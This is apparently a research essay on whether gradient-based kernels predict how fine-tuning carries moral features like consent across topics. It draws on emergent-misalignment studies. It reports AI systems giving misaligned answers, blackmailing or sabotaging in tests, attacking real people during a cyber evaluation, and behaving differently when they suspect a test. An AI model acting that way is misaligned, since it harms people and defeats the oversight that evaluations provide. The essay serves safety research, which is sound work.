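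However, the examples were easy to separate by their text alone. WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads only the text, had an AUC of 0.9998 on them. A gradient score that separates good advice from bad could be responding to the same obvious differences in wording.

The experiments in which every example was bad are more informative. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which kept the topic and format nearly constant. The trained model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest gradient scores and retraining lowered this rate to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random 20% hardly changed it.

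One of the highest-scoring examples advised a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest-scoring examples recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Examples that a judge model rated as more wrong or more overconfident tended to have higher scores, though the correlation was moderate. Neither example length nor the model's loss predicted the score well. This suggests that gradients partly reflect how bad the advice is, even within one topic. Selecting examples by the judge's ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by gradient score, so the score also measures something that the ratings don't.

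The rankings also depended on the model. Rankings from different training seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. All of these scores come from fine-tuned models, so they can't show what the starting checkpoint would have predicted.

### One harmful answer is a poor target

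A gradient score can look superficial because of the answer each example is compared with. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, including one of insecure code. They argue that scoring examples against a single answer favors those that share its words and syntax.

In one case, a model trained partly on misaligned opinions answered a question about getting revenge. Its answer recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the features they activated in a sparse autoencoder, then looked for the groups that most influenced this answer. The top groups included legal terms, tax relief and food. They then replaced the gradient of the answer with the gradient of the model's activation along a direction that represents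 an evil character. With this change, the top groups included oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Both calculations used the same kind of gradient for the training examples, so the change came from the target. A result that favors the surface reading may reflect a badly chosen target rather than how the checkpoint groups situations. But this is a single example, and the second target builds in the distinction the researchers wanted to find.

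Reddy and colleagues compared code with harmful answers alone, so a code example could score highly just because it resembles that model's answers in general, harmful or not. Nadaf's margin is a more neutral remedy, because much of what the misaligned and aligned answers share cancels out.

### Why a real difference can look like chance

Nadaf found a difference between matched datasets before fine-tuning, while Reddy and colleagues found AUCs close to chance. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf also reports Cliff's δ, the probability that a random value from one group is higher than one from the other, minus the reverse probability. It converts directly to an AUC:

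AUC = (1 + δ)/2 = (1 + 0.075)/2 ≈ 0.54

Nadaf's clear paired result becomes an AUC of about 0.54 if we ignore which gradients belong to the same question. That is no stronger than the AUC of 0.552 that Reddy and colleagues found for Qwen.

For example, suppose the score of a piece of code depends mostly on the task it solves, and this part of the score has a standard deviation of 10 across tasks. Each answer also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and insecure answers score 1 point higher on average. Comparing insecure and secure answers from different tasks gives an AUC of only 0.53, because the variation between tasks is much larger than the 1-point difference. Comparing the two answers to the same task removes the variation between tasks, and the insecure one scores higher 76% of the time.

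The closeness of 0.54 and 0.552 is a coincidence all the same, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Nadaf | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matched with insecure code | The same code, written for teaching | Secure code for the same tasks |
| Training side | Signs of the combined gradient of 64 examples | Gradient of one example |
| Target | Misaligned answer minus aligned answer | Misaligned answers only |
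| Each observation is | A test question | A code example |

Nadaf's 69% measures how widely the effect of a whole dataset spreads across questions, while an AUC from Reddy and colleagues measures how well the score sorts individual training examples. A dataset could have a consistent overall effect in one direction even if almost none of its examples stood out.

Pairing can't fully explain Mistral's result before fine-tuning, however. If there had been a small difference in the expected direction, the AUC should have been slightly above 0.5, but it was 0.431. Either Mistral's gradients put secure code closer to harm, or some other difference between the two sets of answers, such as length or comments in the code, outweighs the moral one.

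Reddy and colleagues' data would allow a better test, because the secure and insecure answers respond to the same coding tasks. For each task, one could subtract each answer's similarity to aligned answers to the same test questions, then check which answer scores higher. This would show whether the AUCs before fine-tuning mask a consistent difference, and whether Mistral's reversal remains.

### Intent, stakes, consent and power

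The insecure and educational versions come closer to testing consent than either of the other two moral features. A flaw in the code primarily affects the user who will run it. In the educational version, that user has asked for the code and understands what it does, whereas in the insecure version they don't know about the flaw and never agreed to it.

But the two versions differ in more than consent. In the one without consent, the assistant also deceives the user and sabotages the request instead of following it. The stakes probably differ too, since a flaw in a working program can do more damage than one in a classroom example. A kernel that tracked honesty or obedience but not consent could produce the same 7%.

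The studies provide even less evidence about stakes and power. None of them varied the size of the harm while holding everything else fixed. Paulo and colleagues' ranking of bad advice comes closest, but advice can be completely wrong about something that hardly matters. Power appeared only in Nadaf's test questions. Insecure code pushed less toward the misaligned answer than the educational version did on both questions about seeking power, and on one of the two questions about whether an AI accepts correction. With so few questions, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that what the model learned from insecure code carries over to power.

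A result about intent also may not carry over to consent, because Nadaf interprets the difference as a change in the kind of author the model represents itself as. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers, described as the work of either a reckless, harmful writer or a careful, helpful one. The resulting differences in activations had similar directions across medicine, finance, sports and code, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale where random directions score 0.0008 and identical ones score 1. About 82% of the part shared across topics lay outside the corresponding part for writing style, although style overlapped more across topics, at 0.80. In later experiments, removing or adding these directions changed how often misaligned answers appeared.

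If gradients mainly track the character of a reply's author, they could distinguish insecure code from matched code written for educational purposes, yet fail to distinguish hospital examples by whether the patient consented. A careful assistant would withhold a record after the patient refuses and release it after the patient signs a consent form, so training on either reply would strengthen that character without teaching the model when to release a record.

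A small change to the coding data could separate these possibilities. One version of each request could read "The client has accepted plain-text passwords for this demo. Please build the login page that way," and the other could replace "accepted" with "rejected." The code would be identical and the user would know about the flaw in both versions, so only the client's agreement would change. Researchers could then compare how strongly the first training step on each version pushes a model toward releasing medical records, with and without the patient's consent. If the kernel tracks consent across topics, the rejected version should push harder toward release than the accepted version, mainly when the patient has refused. If the difference is just as large when the patient has agreed, that would suggest a general readiness to comply.

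## Compare the kernel's prediction with what training does

Gradients on insecure code describe a model just before or just after training, but someone deploying the trained model, such as a hospital, cares about how it will answer requests that were not in its training data. To test whether the kernel can predict those answers, researchers have to record its predictions, fine-tune the model and compare the predictions with what the model does. The comparison is informative only if a simpler prediction, such as one based on topic alone, would have been wrong.

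### Freeze the forecasts

The forecast should cover every cell of the crossed set that the training data leave out. Before training starts, researchers should save the forecast, the checkpoint, the training settings and the scoring rule. If a setting needs tuning, such as the λ that stabilizes the converged formula, they should tune it on other topics.

The kernel should be compared with at least three other similarity measures. The first uses only topic. The second uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The third uses the tested model's own activations. To keep the comparison fair, each measure should replace the kernel in the same formula.

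For example, averaging the hospital example's similarity matrix over consent status gives a topic-only version, in which the similarity is 0.58 for two cases from the same topic and 0.13 for two from different topics.

| New situation | One-sided training: kernel | One-sided training: topic | Both medical cells: kernel | Both medical cells: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no consent | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
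| Medical, consent | +0.87 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Banking, no consent | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Banking, consent | +0.16 | +0.22 | −0.75 | 0 |

For one-sided training, the kernel's forecast and the topic-based forecast have a correlation of 0.99, so a result that confirmed the first would confirm the second almost equally well. Contrasting data separate the two forecasts because the two medical cells share a topic but have opposite targets, which cancel in the topic-based forecast and leave it predicting no change anywhere.

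The other rival predictors are harder to distinguish from the kernel. In the earlier example where consent made up only 1% of the activations' squared length, activation similarity had a transfer ratio of 1, so it would predict +1.00 and −1.00 for banking. These predictions are perfectly correlated with the kernel's across the two banking cells, so only the size of the change can distinguish them.

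### Train on one side, both sides and shuffled data

The hospital's one-sided and contrasting datasets each need their own training runs. A third dataset should keep the same medical requests and replies but pair them at random, so consent no longer predicts the reply. Subtracting the effect of training on this third dataset from the effects of the other two removes what the model learns just from practicing refusals and releases.

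Each dataset needs several random seeds, which change the order of the examples and any random starting values. Suppose the gap between banking cases without consent and those with it has a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds. Three seeds then give a standard error of about 0.12, which is small enough to detect the gap of 1.5 that the kernel predicts for the contrasting run, but too large to detect the 0.10 it predicts for the one-sided run. More seeds don't make up for too few topics, because they repeat the training without adding new situations.

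Ordinary cross-entropy training sets no target for the margin, so the margin can keep growing. A ratio is therefore easier to test, namely the change in the consent gap on banking cases divided by the change on new medical cases. In the example, the kernel predicts a ratio of 0.75.

Comparisons should also use runs with similar training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Runs that fitted the advice better gave less aligned answers, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on 320 questions. In some pairs, the run with the lower loss had the better alignment score. The largest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100 on all 320 questions, but 14 to 16 points on a subset of 24. A small test set could easily make one training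 method look safer than another by chance.

### Measure margins and free responses

The behavior margin measures changes that free responses can't show. If the model can only refuse or release the record, raising the margin from −6 to −3 raises the refusal rate from 0.2% to 5%. The same increase from −1 to 2 raises it from 27% to 88%. So a correct forecast of margin changes can give the wrong order of refusal rates if the situations have different starting margins.

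The margin compares two replies that users will not see, so researchers should also sample perhaps 50 free responses per situation. A judge that doesn't know which run produced each response should label it a refusal, a release or neither, and people should check some of the labels.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives a good example of why both measures matter. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful data from four domains, and separately on a harmless mixture of the same size and spread. The average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers rose by 128 after training on the harmful data and by 115 after the harmless data. A judge model labeled 26.9% of free responses misaligned after the harmful data and 1.0% after the harmless data. The two models would have seemed nearly equally dangerous if judged only by the log-probability of bad answers.

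### Some prompts move whatever the data

Nadaf has come closest to running this kind of test. The forecast was the study's first-step reading, in which insecure code pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers than the same code written for teaching did. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset with three seeds and measured the margins again at six checkpoints, from step 20 to step 375.

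Across 75 questions, the first-step readings correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins later moved. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.62 to 0.67, which suggests that questions with unusually large movements raised the first figure. Even so, the readings from before training clearly contained information about the trained model.

Most of that information was about the questions, not the data. The first-step readings for one dataset predicted the effect of the other nearly as well, as expected when the two sets of readings have a correlation of 0.99. If every reading for educational code were 7% lower than the one for insecure code, the two lists would predict each result equally well. Some margins move easily, and gradient length doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the lengths varied by about 26% around their mean while the cosines varied by about 90%.

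The range of 375 steps is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the movement happened early.

| Trained on | Average rise in margin by step 20 | By step 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 37.4 | 39.5 |
| Insecure code for teaching | 34.5 | 35.0 |

On average, about 95% of the final rise had occurred by step 20. The datasets are in the predicted order here, with a gap of 8% at step 20 and 11% at the end. A test of whether the forecast distinguishes between the datasets would correlate, across questions, the difference between the two readings with the difference between the two later movements. Using differences removes the effect of how easily each question moves.

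The models' free responses did not follow the predicted order. Before fine-tuning, none of 400 answers was misaligned. Afterward, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This reversal may not mean much, because the gradient difference and these rates were both small, but it does not support the kernel's prediction for the behavior users would notice.

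Two other results suggest that the first step becomes a poor guide to the effects of longer training. Nadaf compared the margin's gradient with the total weight changes of three published models that had become broadly misaligned. The cosines were about 0.003 to 0.004, against 0.019 for the first step on insecure code. However, those models had trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so the comparison mixes subjects. A large enough weight change can also have a big effect despite a small cosine. The second result came from adding together the weight changes of four models, each trained on a different domain. If outputs were linear in the parameters, the four effects would add up too. Instead, three of the four changes each raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more on their own than the combined change did.

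### Removing the persona subspace

If a forecast succeeds, something in the model must carry the effect from one topic to another. Nadaf tested one candidate, the persona subspace, by intervening during training. This subspace is made up of the activation directions that separate a reckless author from a careful one, with up to four directions at each of three middle layers.

In the first experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. The removal stopped before testing, so any effect had to come from what the weights had learned. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

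The second experiment left the activations intact and filtered the weight gradient to block updates from writing directly into the persona subspace. Misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it.

The first intervention changes gradients as well as activations, so the results don't show that activations rather than gradients matter for generalization. Removing the subspace alters both parts of a weight matrix's gradient, because later layers lose some of their incoming activations and no signal passes back through those directions to earlier layers.

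The filter's failure doesn't refute the kernel either. Suppose a model's output is a × b × x, with a, b and x all equal to 1. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are both 1, so the kernel value is 2. Blocking updates to b halves the kernel value, but training can still reach the same target by changing a. The converged formula's prediction also stays the same when every kernel value is halved. A real model has many more ways to reach a target. For example, an update in an early layer can change the persona activations in later layers without writing into the persona directions.

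The second experiment does count against a simpler explanation, in which training spreads bad behavior mainly by adding the persona directly to the model's activations. Training can still cause some misalignment this way. When Nadaf allowed only updates along the persona directions, misalignment still reached 11.5%, though the model also learned its financial task less well.

Researchers could test a kernel explanation on these interventions without more training. They would compute the training examples' gradients with the subspace removed, and again with the filter on, then take the inner products of each set with the test questions' ordinary gradients. The kernel would explain the results only if the predicted shift toward misaligned answers almost vanished with the subspace removed but remained with the filter on.

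Nadaf acknowledges limits to the experiments. Removing the subspace also cut reckless financial advice, which the model was supposed to learn, from 90.2% of answers to zero. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing a bad character. The drop isn't independent evidence, though, because the same alignment score measured both outcomes. The random directions were also a weak control, since the model uses them much less than the persona subspace. The first experiment trained seven kinds of matrices and the second trained two, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

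The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. So a direction can be important while a model learns a behavior and still account for only part of that behavior later.

### What the test questions predict by themselves

Fine-tuning easily changes a model's answers to some prompts whatever the data, so it helps to know how well one can predict behavior without looking at the training data. Zhang and colleagues tried this with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. For each test question, they recorded the model's activations before fine-tuning and projected them onto 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression to predict from these 150 numbers how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

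The regression explained about 20% to 50% of the variance on questions it had not seen. It worked about as well with activations from the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning. The regression is a demanding baseline for the kernel, which should do better because it also uses the training data.

But the regression predicted the final score, not the change in it. Almost any model may give more harmful answers to a question about weapons than to one about gardening, so the regression could do fairly well using only the question's subject. The final scores also correlated modestly with the pretrained model's scores, at about 0.3. For a kernel test, the baseline should predict the change from each question's starting score.

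Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. Prompts with more overlap shifted in more similar ways during fine-tuning. At the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variance in the similarity of the shifts at layer 32, compared with 3% for random directions. At layer 64, the last before the output, it explained only 26%.

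This fits the idea that training moves similar prompts together, but the result concerns activations, and it gets weaker near the output. The activations for two prompts can shift in the same direction while the model still answers them differently. The measurements also don't show whether the prompts overlapped in topic, format or morally relevant features.

### What carries over in practice

The most encouraging behavioral evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude. It tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve a goal, and compared several kinds of training data.

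| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model's own acceptable responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the model only advises a person who faces an ethical problem, while in the tests it has to act for itself. Training on this dataset still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also led to better results on a separate, broader assessment, where training on the test-like data helped little.

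This seems to favor the moral reading, since the advice shares principles with the tests but not their format. But the result for the model's own responses may be weak because the model already writes acceptable responses most of the time, so training on them leaves little room for improvement.

In the final step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The training side of a kernel forecast therefore has to use the real responses, because a forecast that replaced them with a short "No, I won't do that" would have missed this difference.

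Format and character had effects too. Adding descriptions of software tools to training conversations made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the moral principle was still partly tied to surface features.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large mixture of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the documents looked nothing like the test. The researchers say they can't fully explain why their methods work, and they did not compare gradients.

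But according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The starting checkpoint may be part of the reason. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how they should behave before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the documents. A kernel could explain this difference because it depends on the checkpoint, whereas a similarity score based only on the fine-tuning text would be the same for both models.

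### Did the kernel cause the transfer?

Suppose the hospital trains the model on both kinds of medical case, and the model then protects a bank customer's records when the customer has refused and releases them when the customer has agreed. The free responses would look the same whether the starting checkpoint already had a clear cross-topic contrast for consent, which training used, or had none and the model formed a general feature for consent during training.

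Training checkpoints can help tell these apart. If the consent gap in banking grows along with the one in medicine, at about the predicted ratio and while the gradient features are still stable, the starting kernel is a plausible cause. If the banking gap changes only after the gradient features do, the starting kernel can't be the explanation. The spillover theorem from Awasthi and colleagues doesn't help here because it doesn't determine the direction of the change.

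Even if the kernel's forecast is correct, similar activations or wording could explain the result, because they usually accompany gradient similarity. Stronger evidence requires changing the kernel and seeing whether transfer changes with it. One way, following Li and colleagues, is to train two copies of a model on different documents, compute each copy's kernel, and then fine-tune both on the same medical cases. The copy with the higher transfer ratio should improve more on consent in banking, relative to its own starting margins.

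Another test is to keep the checkpoint fixed and vary the data. From a large pool of medical pairs, researchers could choose two training sets that are equally close to the banking cases in embeddings and activations but have predicted transfer ratios of 0.75 and 0.25. They would train the checkpoint separately on each set until the consent gap in medicine was the same. If the first set then produced a banking gap about three times as large as the second, the difference would be hard to explain without the kernel. If the banking gaps were equal, the kernel's prediction would have failed, even though the model had learned to respect consent.

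## Judge how far a result reaches beyond the tested situations

Suppose the kernel passes every test so far. Situations that share consent status or stakes have higher kernel similarity across all the tested topics, and fine-tuning confirms the forecasts. These results don't yet show that the pattern holds for untested topics, where the hospital would like to rely on it, or for situations in which a model could gain real power, where AI developers would.

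### Features that vary with consent

Minimal pairs keep the wording almost constant, but changing "permits" to "forbids" not only removes consent but also introduces a disagreement and makes the tone more serious. If the kernel groups situations by seriousness, every topic could show a positive contrast for consent.

Adding topics helps rule out features that match the consent labels by chance, but not features that regularly change with consent. Suppose the checkpoint has 50 features unrelated to consent, and each shifts up or down at random in each topic's pair. With six topics, a feature has a 1/32 chance of shifting the same way in all of them, so we would expect one or two of the 50 to match the consent labels perfectly. With twelve topics, the expected number falls to 0.02. But seriousness tends to rise whenever someone refuses, so it could still match the labels across a hundred topics.

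People who haven't seen the results should choose the new topics. Comparing cases in different languages, such as English medical cases and Turkish banking cases, removes shared words, though a good translator will preserve the tone. New authors help because a single writer, human or AI, may have a habit such as making requests shorter when consent is absent. The contrast should then use only pairs of situations written by different authors.

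Adversarial pairs test a specific rival feature. Someone who doubts the result writes situations in which consent and seriousness come apart, such as these two:

- "My father died this morning. He wanted me to have his letters. Please unlock the folder."
- "haha, sam says i'm not allowed to post his karaoke video. can you post it for me?"

The hospital's cases without consent should be closer to the karaoke request if the kernel tracks consent, and closer to the request about the letters if it tracks seriousness. The two requests differ in other ways too, so the test needs many such pairs.

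Researchers can also use the gradients to find rival explanations they hadn't considered. They can take the difference vector for consent, compute its inner product with the gradient features of thousands of ordinary requests, and read the hundred requests with the highest values. If these are mostly requests for condolence letters and legal notices, the vector may well be tracking seriousness instead of consent. A search like this always turns up something, so researchers need to test the new explanation on newly written pairs.

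### Coverage

A situation may also be far from everything in the training data. For example, a crossed set about power might include supervisors who borrow cars, but the worrying case is a model that could lock its operators out of a power grid.

One can measure this distance by reading the kernel as a Gaussian process, which treats the changes in margin as random before training and uses the kernel values as their covariances. As Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024) explain in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, training a wide network by gradient descent is equivalent to computing the mean of such a process after it has taken in noise-free data. The converged formula gives this mean. The process also has a variance, which starts at k(x, x) and falls by kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ after training. Dividing the second by the first gives

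coverage of x = kₓᵀ K⁻¹ kₓ / k(x, x)

Coverage is the share of the prior variance that training removes. *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) interprets the remaining variance geometrically, as the squared distance between the new situation's gradient features and the nearest combination of the training situations' gradient features. This distance depends on the training situations but not on their targets. The hospital's contrasting data and the version with shuffled replies therefore have the same coverage, although the model can learn about consent only from the unshuffled data.

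In the invented consent example, with many training cases in both medical cells, banking cases without consent have

kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ = (0.16 + 0.10)² / (2 × 1.16) + (0.16 − 0.10)² / (2 × 0.08) ≈ 0.052

Banking cases of this kind share a variance of 0.62. The training data account for about 8% of it and leave the rest undetermined. For a single request, which also has its own peculiarities and a k(x, x) of 1, they account for only 5% of the variance. The formula still predicts a change of 0.75 because it magnifies a small difference in similarity.

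Coverage of the gap between banking cases with and without consent is much higher.

| Change in banking | Prediction | Standard deviation before training | Standard deviation after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin without consent | +0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 8% |
| Average of the margins with and without consent | 0 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Gap between the two margins | +1.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 56% |

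The 56% is the square of the transfer ratio, 0.75. Training on medical cases therefore lets us predict a lot about how far apart the two banking margins will be, but little about where they will lie. On these numbers, there is almost a one-in-three chance that the model will lean toward refusing both kinds of banking request or toward releasing both.

These standard deviations depend on the assumed scale of the prior. Multiplying every kernel value by four would double the standard deviations without changing the predictions or the coverage. The assumed scale is probably too small, because it implies a typical gap of about 0.4 between the two medical margins, while the training targets differ by 2.

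The converged formula gives a single answer because gradient descent in the kernel regime picks the smallest parameter change that fits the data. Many other changes fit equally well, and the variance describes how much their predictions differ. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) estimates this spread by adding random noise to a network's parameters many times and training a linearized copy from each starting point. A different optimizer, later fine-tuning or a changing kernel could lead the hospital's model to one of the other solutions. The model might then behave the same on medical cases but differently at the bank.

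In Ananth and Yue's tests on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, this kind of variance had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the size of the error, which is some evidence that it tracks real errors. They also used it to choose new training data, by repeatedly picking the configuration with the most remaining variance and then updating the variances of the others. A hospital could choose new topics in the same way before anyone writes the replies. But both papers linearize around an already trained network, and neither used language models, so the size of the correlation may not carry over.

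### No similarity to the training data

If a new situation has a kernel value of zero with every training example, its coverage and predicted change are both zero. Wilson and colleagues' formula for the mean then reduces to the prior mean, which for fine-tuning is the starting checkpoint's output. In such a situation, a model that would have locked out its operators before fine-tuning would still do so afterward, however well it had learned to respect consent in training.

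Exact zeros are unlikely in practice, since the common part of the kernel connects nearly all inputs. Real networks may also behave differently far from their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs get further from that data, predictions often approach a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. That guess would be refusal after refusal-only training, and close to even odds after training on equal numbers of refusals and releases. A pilot run should therefore include a few probes far from the training data, to test whether they keep the checkpoint's behavior or drift toward the average reply in that data.

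### When the model recognizes a test

A real situation can also differ from the tested ones by not being a test. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute ran a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

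A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that whether a model detects a test, whether it changes its behavior as a result, and whether it has an internal representation of the test that researchers can steer vary partly independently. But there are signs that recognizing a test affects what Mythos 5.2 does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

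The starting checkpoint may already represent the difference between test prompts and ordinary conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate the two, and the best layer reached an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Even base models showed some separation, which grew after supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so differences in style could explain part of the separation. A feature that a probe can detect may also have little effect on kernel similarity.

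If looking like a test affects the contrast, a crossed set can't reveal it, because every situation in the set looks somewhat like a test: short and tidy, with one obvious issue to notice. Suppose that 0.04 of the cross-topic contrast of 0.06 arises only when both situations look like tests, perhaps because the checkpoint uses the same parameters to work out what is being tested. For real banking requests, the contrast with the hospital's test-like training data would then be 0.02. The predicted change for those requests would be 0.25, even though every test in the crossed set would still have given 0.75.

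Stakes are more difficult, because high stakes can make a model suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to deployed models, so a model could reasonably suspect an evaluation from the task alone. The high-stakes version would then look more like a test in every topic, and a kernel that grouped situations by how much they look like tests would seem to group them by stakes.

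According to the same case study, such tasks would raise the same suspicion if they did occur in deployment. A model might then carry over what it learned in tests because the real case looks like a test too. This isn't always reassuring. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber evaluations, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

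Researchers can look for this feature by writing two versions of each situation, one that keeps the tidy form and one that embeds the same request in the clutter of a real working day. Better formatting alone may not be enough for larger models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain why. In models under 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking inputs made up over 90% of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while remembered benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%.

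What a model is told about a test can also change its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct or an incorrect objective shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed. peralice describes these results as very tentative.

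A kernel study could therefore compute the cross-topic contrast with no introduction, with a line saying that the request is an evaluation, and with a line saying that the evaluation is about consent. If the contrast appears only with the line about consent, the checkpoint probably groups the situations by what the test appears to measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another check, comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. A higher rate during evaluations suggests that they are unrealistic, but a model that never mentions a test may still have recognized one.

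### How much a broad pass should count

A reasonable reply is that every empirical science generalizes from limited observations. Doctors use a trial of a few thousand patients to treat millions. One can always imagine another unmeasured feature, so a useful objection has to name the feature and predict where the pattern will break. If similarity follows consent across forty topics and several languages, and also in the pairs that skeptics wrote to break the pattern, then consent is a better explanation than an unnamed feature that matches it every time. A model that recognizes a test also won't necessarily do better on it. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations.

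Skeptics can accept most of this and still doubt that the result extends to situations where a model has real power. A good drug trial samples patients similar to those who will take the drug, but nobody can sample situations in which a model could take over a power grid. Scientists do extrapolate far beyond their data, but they usually rely on a mechanism they have reason to think still operates there. The kernel could be such a mechanism, but because its coverage is low, it leaves a model's behavior far from the tested situations mostly undetermined. The result on six models also doesn't settle which way the next model will err. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

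The skeptics have the better case about situations where a model has real power, but for ordinary requests, passing a broad range of tests seems to me good evidence. The difference is that researchers can keep sampling ordinary requests after deployment and correct the forecast when it is wrong.

The two sides could agree in advance on what would change their minds. Supporters of the consent explanation should give it up if a rival feature, named beforehand, better predicts both similarity and trained behavior in new situations. They should also give it up for practical purposes if the transfer ratio falls close to zero on realistic requests, though a failure on one odd topic wouldn't be enough. Skeptics should accept the explanation for ordinary requests if training has the predicted effects in situations they choose after the forecasts are frozen, including some that the model can't distinguish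 from real use.

Nobody can safely test a model by giving it real power, so that case needs a different experiment. Researchers could sort held-out situations by coverage and compare the forecasts with trained behavior at 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. For a claim about consent, they should measure coverage of the difference between paired cases. If the forecasts are as accurate at 5% as at 40%, supporters have a real argument for extending the result further. If the forecasts fail at 10% and the power-grid case has 2% coverage, both sides should agree that passing the test is very little evidence about that case. Even if the forecasts succeed at 5%, skeptics could still object that researchers can compute the kernel only on a written description of the power grid, which the model may treat as a test.
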